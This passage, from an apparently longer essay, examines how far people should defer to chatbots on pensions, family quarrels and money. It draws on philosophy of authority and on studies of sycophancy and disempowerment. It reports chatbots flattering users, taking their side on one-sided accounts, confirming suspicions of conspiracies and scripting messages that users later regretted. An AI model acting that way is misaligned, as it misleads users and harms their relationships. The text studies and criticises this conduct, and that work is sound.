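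At 13%, the chatbot's answer has an 80% chance of being right whether you agree with it or not, so your opinion adds no information and pre-empting gives exactly the right confidence. A novice who has read the same material as an expert and understood less of it is roughly in this situation, but a user who knows things about their own life that they haven't typed in is not.

### When the authority is an AI

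*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends this debate to AI systems. Lange starts from Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority, which is substantially better placed than you to reach the truth about some subject, and is able and prepared to use that advantage to help you. The definition also requires that you correctly recognise this.

Lange argues that some AI systems meet the definition, at least if authority depends on being reliable and better placed, and doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate. He calls them artificial epistemic authorities. Some medical and financial systems already give more accurate answers than people do, and the gap between such a system and its user resembles the gap between an expert and a layperson. If track records justify pre-emption for human experts, they seem to justify it even more for a machine that makes fewer errors and never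 gets tired. But Lange rejects this conclusion because he thinks AI strengthens three standard objections to pre-emption.

An authority may have missed something you know. You can often tell when a human expert has, because they ask a question that reveals the gap or admit they haven't heard of your situation. Lange worries that an AI's general success will lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know. The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang suggests the problem may be worse, because seeing the AI's reasoning led people to make less use of information they knew the AI lacked.

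Another objection, which Lange credits to Lackey, is that people who grow up trusting bad authorities lose the means of finding out that they have been misled if they let those authorities' words replace their own reasons. Lange thinks AI could make this situation harder to escape, because it can shape what users see and because it lacks the usual signs of a failing expert, such as hesitation or incoherence. The point about missing signs seems overstated for chatbots, which do hedge and contradict themselves, but users can't count on those signs appearing when an answer is wrong.

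Lange's remaining concern is that deferring to a machine can leave people without reasons of their own. A doctor who drops a diagnosis because a scan-reading system disagrees gives up the reasons for it and may get none in return, since the system outputs only a verdict. A chatbot will give reasons on request, and a user who understands and checks them has something better than deference. Merely finding them convincing leaves the user in a weaker position, because a chatbot can argue fluently for a wrong answer, and its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

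Lange therefore recommends a total evidence view, in which an AI's output contributes to your reasons without replacing them. He turns it into a rule. You should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances. For the pension question, they would look like this:

- The question is outside the subject in which the AI has proved reliable. It might have done well on US federal tax, for example, when your pension is in Canada.
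- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors. Perhaps it has already confused two types of account.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees, such as an accountant or another AI system.
- You have relevant information that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as the letter from the pension company.

In the last case, Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking again, or weighing it yourself. Asking a chatbot again takes little effort and is often the better choice, because the missing fact can then change the answer even if the user doesn't know how much weight to give it.

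Lange's rule is similar to what Constantin and Grundmann recommend, though the argument for it is more distinctive. Both say to defer unless an exception applies, and both limit deference to the authority's own subject and make an exception for evidence the authority has ignored. In the worked example, someone who applied Lange's rule literally would follow the chatbot with the same 80% confidence as someone who pre-empted, although the total evidence view itself supports only 73%. For most everyday questions, both sides would give a chatbot user nearly the same advice about what to believe.

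Read strictly, Lange's rule would keep people from deferring to a general-purpose chatbot on most personal questions. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in a defined subject, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come close. A chatbot, however, answers questions on almost any subject, and users rarely know which subjects anyone has tested it on. They could still treat its answer as evidence, but they would need some idea of how strong that evidence was.

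### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat an AI system as an authority, no matter how accurate it becomes. The simplest argument is that an authority must know or understand far more about a subject than a novice does. On this view, knowledge and understanding require beliefs, which LLMs don't have.

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes Rico Hauswald's opposing view. Hauswald notes that people's relationships with chatbots have much the same structure as novices' relationships with experts. One could respond by denying that LLMs are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the concept of authority, and Hauswald chooses the last. On the revised account, you defer to something when you treat facts about it as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what you believe. An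 LLM's outputs can serve as such signs if they are reliably connected to the truth, whether or not the LLM believes anything.

Treating an AI as an authority is only a small step from Zagzebski's view. She already allowed that a GPS system can be authoritative for its user, and Baril reports that she says the same of thermometers. She adds that authority between people is stronger because it also involves trust in a person.

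Mizrahi gives two reasons for resisting the change. One is that LLMs may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense that they produce words without regard for whether they are true. The other is that they can't take responsibility for their output or answer for mistakes. Either way, Mizrahi argues, they don't deserve the respect we owe to an authority. Hauswald has replied in the journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with an article titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* This is a good question, because a thermometer has no regard for truth either, and we still trust its readings. If an LLM's answers on pension tax are right 95% of the time, this disregard for truth doesn't make them less likely to be true.

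The argument from responsibility is stronger. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This looks too strict as a claim about evidence. If you had tested a system on a thousand questions and found it reliable, you would have a reason to believe its next answer even if its maker took no responsibility for it. But few users have done such testing. They rely on the assumption that someone else has, and that this person would have something to lose if the answers were bad.

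Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects to Hauswald's definition on different grounds. The definition would make a tree's rings an authority on its age because they reliably indicate it, and Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. He also doubts that a new definition helps anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe. He proposes reasoning about an AI as if it were a person giving testimony, and checking in each case whether the differences between an AI and a person affect the question.

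The central issue in *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) is understanding. The paper draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through the knower's intellectual abilities. On this approach, an expert gets things right by exercising those abilities and by understanding the subject. Ferrario and colleagues argue that AI systems do neither, so accuracy alone can't make them experts. But they allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

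The financial planner Danielle Harrison, for example, knew which facts the model was missing. She and the model together might deserve a client's trust when the model alone would not. A person with no training in the subject can use the same model without forming an expert hybrid with it. If this is right, the most trustworthy AI advice may often come from a professional who uses AI.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) separates reliably passing on truths from understanding why they are true. If you only want to know whether a withdrawal is taxable, reliable transmission is enough. A source with understanding is more valuable when your case is unusual, because it can work out that the standard answer doesn't apply. However, people can test how well a system handles unusual cases without settling whether it truly understands.

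A recent debate concerns whether AI systems resemble experts or instruments. Defenders of trust in AI often argue that a specialist is as much a "black box" to a patient as an AI system is, so if it is reasonable to trust one, it should be reasonable to trust the other. *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Boisseau, 2026) disputes that a shared degree of opacity makes them alike in this way or justifies the same blind trust. The two do differ in kind, because other doctors can question a specialist and follow the answer, while nobody may be able to trace how a large model reached its conclusion.

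Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other and that AI may be a new case that fits both. We trust an instrument such as a thermometer because someone has tested it against known temperatures, and an expert such as an accountant partly because we can ask questions and look into the accountant's standing. People can check a chatbot in both ways, but test results are probably the better evidence, since skill at answering questions is what makes a chatbot convincing in the first place.

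A chatbot's answer about a pension is worth following if the chatbot is right more often than the user on such questions. Whether it counts as an "authority" matters little to someone deciding what to believe. It is still difficult for the user to know whether the chatbot is right more often.

### How a layperson can tell

People consult experts on questions they can't judge themselves, which makes it hard to know which expert to trust. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) discusses five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two human experts disagree. Bell argues that three of them (agreement among experts, past record and signs of bias) matter in the same way when choosing between AI systems, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be correct. Some of the three are harder to apply to a chatbot than others.

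Goldman begins with the arguments that the experts offer. A novice may not be able to judge the premises but can still notice which expert answers objections more quickly and fully, and can take this as an indirect sign of competence. This test almost completely fails for chatbots, because they answer every objection immediately and can argue either side. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, students who got no feedback were persuaded about as easily by a chatbot that had been arguing for wrong answers as by one that had been arguing for right ones. Asking a chatbot for its reasons is still worthwhile when the user can check them, for example by looking up the tax rule it cites.

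Agreement among experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman argues that a guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word if they would have repeated whatever the guru said. Many people would naturally check one chatbot's answer with another. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is 94% likely to be right. If half of each one's errors are shared, the figure falls to 87.5%, and if they make exactly the same errors, it is 80%, no better than asking one. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors. Official guidance from a tax office is a better check, as is an accountant who didn't get the answer from a chatbot.

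People also rely on what Goldman calls meta-experts, who assess other experts and award credentials such as degrees. Licences and legal duties provide some of the same assurance about human advisers. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are scores on professional exams and evaluations by independent researchers. These are informative but need careful reading. A person who passes an accountancy exam can usually also notice when a client has left out something important, because the same training teaches both. A model's exam score is weaker evidence of that skill, since exam questions generally include all the facts needed to answer them. The score may also come from an earlier version of the model, or from one given different instructions.

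Checking for interests and biases is still sensible, though it means examining the company behind the chatbot. A novice can find out who runs the service and how it makes money. But the system prompt is normally hidden, and even the provider may not know about a bias that comes from the training data. A user can therefore find reasons for suspicion but can rarely rule bias out.

Goldman considers an expert's track record the most promising evidence of whether to trust them. A novice can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, a user can ask a chatbot questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Chatbots are easier to test this way than people, since few accountants would answer fifty test questions before a first meeting. People also respond to such evidence when they have it,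 as the students Jones and colleagues studied did once they could see the correct answers.

A few correct answers prove little, however. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time will get ten test questions in a row right about 11% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. Ten correct answers are therefore some evidence that a chatbot is the more accurate kind, but they don't rule out the less accurate one. Twenty in a row are much stronger evidence, because the chances fall to about 1% and 36%. The test questions also have to resemble the ones that matter. Most people can check what a chatbot tells them about their own town or job, but that reveals little about how accurate it is on pension tax.

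On the pre-emption view, all this checking may seem inconsistent with deferring. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says on its authority. Much of the tension disappears once we separate evidence about the source from evidence about the question. You can study a chatbot's record, decide that it is much better than you at tax questions, and then put aside your own guess about the withdrawal. The separation is harder to make in the millstones case, because an absurd answer is evidence about both the source and the question.

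### Trust that follows reliability

These tests all help meet one condition: your trust in an AI should depend on how reliable it is on each subject, so that you would trust it less if it were less reliable. Being right about its reliability by luck is not enough. Someone who is 80% confident in everything a chatbot outputs happens to have the right level of confidence if it is right 80% of the time. But if an update made it less accurate, their confidence would stay at 80% and would not protect them from the extra errors.

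The condition has to apply subject by subject because an AI can be more accurate than you on average but less accurate on some subjects. Suppose you ask a chatbot equal numbers of questions about how retirement accounts work and how the rules apply to unusual cases, and it gets 95% of the first kind right and 65% of the second. On your own, you would get 75% of either kind right. Always following the chatbot would make you right 80% of the time, but following it on how accounts work and trusting yourself on the unusual cases would make you right 85% of the time. If you knew only the chatbot's average, you would have no reason to treat the two kinds of question differently.

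An AI's reliability on a subject also depends on how the user asks. The same chatbot may give reliable answers to an accountant who describes a case fully and mislead a client who leaves out a second pension. A published accuracy figure applies to a user only if they give the model roughly the same information as the testers did.

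## Personal decisions: flattery, one-sided accounts and delegated judgement

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother £5,000. She says he took two years to repay the last loan and called her selfish when she hesitated this time. No office can check the chatbot's answer, as a tax office could if she had asked about a pension withdrawal. The chatbot has only her account of the quarrel, and the right choice depends partly on what she cares about.

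### One side of the story

One person's account is weak evidence about who is at fault, because people on both sides of a quarrel tend to blame each other. Suppose that people who ask for advice about a quarrel are in the right half the time. Those in the right blame the other person 90% of the time, and those in the wrong do so 70% of the time. If someone blames the other person, the probability that they are in the right is:

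0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56

The complaint has raised the probability by only six points, so an adviser who tells the woman that her brother is exploiting her claims much more than her story supports. A family friend might know more, and a mediator would talk to the brother. A chatbot has no outside knowledge of the family and can't talk to him, but it can ask her what he would say or point out that it has only her side.

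In its study of guidance conversations, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude also sometimes helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

The woman's values matter as much as the facts. Two sisters with the same savings and the same brother could reasonably make different choices if one cares most about keeping the family together and the other about never being short of money again. This also makes it hard to check a chatbot's track record on such decisions, because there is no agreed right answer to compare its advice with.

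### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but many feel uneasy about depending on one to learn whether eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call this kind of dependence moral deference, and they disagree about whether the unease is justified.

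Some kinds of deference seem worse than others. If the woman asks how often people repay a second family loan, she defers only about a fact, and Howell sees no special problem with that, even if the answer settles what she ought to do. Howell finds it somewhat troubling if she instead tells the chatbot that she values both loyalty and security and lets it work out which option serves those values better, and more so if she can't tell which of her values the answer depends on. It is most troubling when someone asks the chatbot what to value, such as whether family loyalty should come before her own security, and adopts whatever answer it gives.

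One possible explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, since people disagree about moral questions and can't easily check anyone's record. This difficulty applies to any actual chatbot. But Howell argues that it can't be the whole explanation, because using the app still seems wrong even if we know it is reliable.

Another explanation, which Howell takes from Alison Hills, is that people who defer can form a true belief without understanding why it is true. On Hills's account, people who understand something can explain it in their own words and apply it to similar cases. If the woman refuses the loan only because a chatbot advised her to, she won't know whether the same answer holds when her daughter asks.

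Howell thinks this is important but incomplete. One of his invented characters, Urkel, has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgements from the app and reasons from there. Another, Ursula, reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but can't explain why. We admire Ursula rather than Urkel, even though he understands more.

Howell's own answer is that a belief taken from an app can be isolated from the user's character. A generous person wants to give, notices when to give and feels good afterwards. A user can believe she should give because an app says so, without having any of these traits. Acting on that belief shows that she wants to do the right thing, which is a virtue, but it doesn't show that she is generous.

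Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a better moral judge is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. If the woman knows that she judges her brother unfairly when she is angry, insisting on her own verdict puts his interests at risk for the sake of her independence. Howell can accept this, because he agrees that people should often defer and claims only that reaching the same knowledge without deferring would be better still.

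Deferring to others about what we should do can't be a problem in general. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that deferring about etiquette or logic seems appropriate, and that children need to defer about morality to learn it.

Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* defends a middle position, a presumption against moral deference that good reasons can override. He distinguishes forming a belief on trust from keeping it on trust. Nobody minds if, twenty years from now, you believe some fact about arctic foxes only because someone told you, but it is more disappointing if that is still your only reason for believing it wrong to hunt them to extinction. On this view, the woman can act on a trustworthy adviser's verdict if her brother needs an answer tonight, but she should think the question through afterwards.

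Knutzen argues, in part, that people should be able to justify their choices to each other. If the brother asks why she refused, "the chatbot recommended it" gives him no reason he can accept or dispute. Knutzen also worries that mistakes spread easily among people who defer a lot. This worry seems stronger for chatbots than for priests or friends, because a few models advise many millions of people.

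These arguments apply only partly to decisions that aren't moral. Choosing between two jobs usually wrongs nobody, so there is less need to justify the choice to others. But it depends even more on the person's own aims, and a chatbot has only the information about those that the person has revealed. The philosophers disagree mainly about adopting an adviser's verdict, which leaves plenty of room for asking a chatbot for facts, options or the brother's possible point of view. The case for adopting a verdict assumes that the adviser has better judgement than the person asking, and a chatbot that tends to side with its user does not meet that condition.

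### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Early research mostly measured agreement with false claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader form that they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

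Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it, through the training described earlier:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Someone who has just described a quarrel may prefer "you have every right to refuse" to "he may have found it humiliating to ask".
2. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices. If people tend to choose validation, the preference model gives validating answers higher scores.
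3. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.
4. The chatbot applies what it has learned to everyone, including people who are in the wrong.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that 30% of a model's possible answers take the user's side, and that all the answers are otherwise equally good. If training favours the highest-scoring of four candidate answers, even a tiny bonus for taking the user's side means that an answer that does so will be favoured whenever the four include one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, which would weaken the effect.

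Anthropic researchers found evidence for this explanation. Their 2024 paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes sycophancy as a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". Models may also learn flattery from the text they are first trained on.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most data on human preferences reflect what people want in the short term, so training on them may not serve people's long-term interests. Developers now supplement human ratings with training data based on written principles, which gives them a way to counteract this problem.

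### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on three sets of questions. Their main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure appears to be an average of percentage-point differences, and the three sets are worth considering separately.

The most informative set contains 3,027 general requests for advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rate averaged 48 points higher, at about 87%. These percentages cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027. A 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng and colleagues reports that the models still endorsed actions far more often than humans when the other answers were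 included.

In another set, 2,000 people had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong, and the community had decided that they were. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. But the researchers made the models choose between two verdicts, and random choice would have favoured the poster about half the time, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly.

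The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Models endorsed 47% of these, again counting only clear answers. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those they used.

In Anthropic's guidance study, from spring 2026, an automated grader checked real conversations for whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and was frank. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships make up 12% of guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

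The 9% is consistent with the much higher rates in Cheng and colleagues' tests, because endorsing someone's plan is often the right response and Anthropic's grader counted only excessive agreement.

Anthropic suggests that pushback from users helps to explain Claude's high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

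However, pushback seems to explain very little of the gap. If it adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy, then a six-point increase in pushback would add only about half a point overall (0.06 × 9). Even if every user had pushed back, the rate would be 18%, still below the 25% for relationships. Pushback may have a larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere, but one-sided stories and strong feelings probably matter more. The grader's criteria may also exaggerate the effect of pushback, because they include abandoning a position under challenge, which Claude can only do when a user pushes back.

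Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified common ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships around them. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

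Anthropic tested the result on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations as if the earlier replies were their own, which makes it harder to change course because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

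In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain because Anthropic changed many things between the two models and did not train a version without the new data for comparison. Anthropic also graded the results with one of its own models, although staff checked some by hand. The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so the halved rate doesn't show that sycophancy in everyday relationship advice fell from 25% to about 12%.

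### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 US participants in total, to see how sycophantic advice affects people in a conflict. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. They then wrote to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

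In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares ratings from people who got the sycophantic version with ratings from those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
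|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, presumably because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. In the chat, the groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale in how strongly they believed they were in the right, and by half a point in their willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

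This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. If so, a chatbot could help by asking the woman how her brother saw the conversation.

The experiments do not show how people would have reacted to balanced advice or to none. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the critical model disapproved of people whatever they had done, and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of those who became keener to apologise may have had little to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that sycophancy leads people to the wrong conclusion, because in those cases outsiders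 had judged the person to be in the wrong.

Participants rated sycophantic replies, which took their side, 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the model again, and they trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more. Approval increased their trust, although an adviser that approves of everything would earn less trust if trust depended on reliability.

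People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when the same reply was labelled as human-written, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warm tone made no difference to their judgement either, which suggests that making a chatbot sound less friendly would not solve the problem. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, and the effects were stronger among those who considered their adviser objective. People who go to a chatbot because they expect it to be impartial may therefore be especially easy to mislead.

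### Handing over the decision

A chatbot can also weaken people's control over their lives by doing what they ask. Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, searched for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

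Claude could affect the woman's decision in all three ways. It could convince her that her brother is a manipulator when he is only short of money. It could lead her to put financial prudence ahead of a loyalty that matters more to her. Or it could write him a cold message that she sends unchanged, although she would never have written it that way herself.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, where that potential is always present because doctors control access to treatment and shape what patients believe about their own health. But a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest.

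An automated classifier rated each conversation. The rates below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

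These rates include coding and other technical work, where the problem hardly arises. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with just over 1% in business and finance. The 8% partly reflects how people ask for advice. For example, a user who regularly delegates significant decisions by asking "what should I do" fits the description of moderate potential for distorted action, even if the advice is excellent.

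The rates of severe cases are also less certain than they look. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe for distorted action, these errors would account for more than half of the reported rate of 1 in 6,000. The rates could also be too low, because an initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

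Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, values that aren't theirs or actions that don't fit their values. Deference alone doesn't qualify, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give authority to someone else. Sharma and colleagues don't consider losing a skill necessarily disempowering either, citing people who forget how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

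This standard is more permissive than Howell's. If a chatbot correctly worked out what the woman's own values implied and she followed its advice, Sharma and colleagues would see no disempowerment, but Howell would still think it better if she had reached the decision herself. Their standard seems more useful for judging whether advice has harmed someone, while Howell's explains why people might want to rely less on advice even when it is good.

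When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, which a one-sided account reveals least about. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. When users' value judgements were at risk, Claude often judged someone's character, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected.

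For actions, Claude usually provided a complete script. Some users repeatedly asked it what to write to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and it gave them exact wording, emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. They appeared to send the messages with little or no change. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages to partners, former partners and relatives. Many of these users soon regretted the messages, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

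The researchers found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of distorted action in about 1 in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgements. They consider these figures a lower limit, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. The signs are only indirect evidence of harm, since nobody followed up with the users or heard from the people who received the messages.

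Some users also treated Claude as an authority with better judgement than their own, which the researchers call authority projection. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Treating Claude as an authority can be reasonable, but among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual distortion were more common when users did so.

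As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people tended to approve of the advice at the time. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, probably because most of them still held those beliefs.

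These results show why approval is a poor guide to the quality of personal advice, even though people who rate conversations are not typical users and never saw what Claude might have written instead. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

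To find out whether training encourages disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite them. Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers checked whether selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest would make disempowering ones more common. It made little difference, so the preference model neither favoured such answers, as users appeared to, nor made them less common.

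Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users often ask Claude to decide for them and it does. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still write the woman's message to her brother, and she could send it without making up her own mind. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users from time to time, or learn enough about users' values to tailor advice to them, but they tested neither idea.

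## How good AI financial advice is

Financial advice is easier to check than advice about a family quarrel, because tax questions have right answers and economists can estimate how a savings plan will turn out. But whether it is good also depends on what it is compared with and who receives it. Advice to invest more might improve on what most people do now, fall short of what a human adviser would recommend, and be wrong for someone who owes money on a credit card at 22%.

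### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, estimated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice on spending and investing throughout their adult lives. They used a life cycle model, which is a mathematical description of one person's finances from starting work to death. Each year the simulated person earns money, pays tax, spends some of what is left and saves the rest. Chance determines pay, job losses, investment returns and the age of death. Economists normally use such a model to calculate the best choices a person could make given these risks. Choukhmane and colleagues did that too, but they also ran the model with choices taken from a chatbot's advice:

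1. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described the person's finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to invest. After checks for quality, 952 sets of messages remained.
2. For each simulated person in each year, they picked messages by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures with the simulated person's own.
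3. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend and to put into safe assets, diversified share funds, individual shares and other risky assets such as crypto or gold.
5. The life cycle model applied those amounts, drew the year's luck and moved the person on by a year.

They repeated this for 1,000 simulated people from age 22 to a maximum of 90. One 26-year-old, for example, earned $68,810, had $24,380 saved and was assigned a message from someone who wanted to "go out more and enjoy my life". GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15 to 25% of pay and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, about 70% of it in diversified share funds.

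Messages from ordinary people make the test more realistic because they leave out so much. People's descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount.

The simulation leaves out housing, insurance and borrowing, so it can't test David Kendrick's choice between paying off debt and adding to his Roth IRA.

### Compared with what people do now

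A third of the people who wrote the messages owned no shares, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, almost everyone who followed the advice had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. On average they held about 65% of their savings in shares. The proportion fell after about age 45, in line with standard theory, because older people have fewer years of earnings left to make up for a loss.

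Despite the evidence on sycophancy, GPT-5.2 mostly didn't endorse whatever people were already doing with their money. For example, 84% of its answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, usually as an emergency fund, although only 6% of people had brought this up. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that the researchers were "somewhat surprised by how good the advice was", given the questions people had asked.

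The lifetime comparison is biased in favour of the advice, though, because it compares real people, who face unexpected bills and break resolutions, with simulated people who follow the advice every year for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated how a single round of advice would change the message-writers' actual finances. It would raise the proportion who own shares by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average proportion of savings held in shares by about 5 points. These gains are much smaller, but closer to what one conversation could achieve. Both calculations assume that people follow the advice, so neither shows how much the advice would change what people do.

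### Where the advice goes wrong

GPT-5.2 relied heavily on simple rules. In the simulation, 31% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. Round numbers do little harm in themselves, but they suggest that the advice only roughly accounts for a person's situation.

It also had people save too much, at least by the standards of the life cycle model. The model adds up the satisfaction a person gets from each year's spending and multiplies later years by a discount factor, β:

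lifetime satisfaction = u(c₀) + β × u(c₁) + β² × u(c₂) + …

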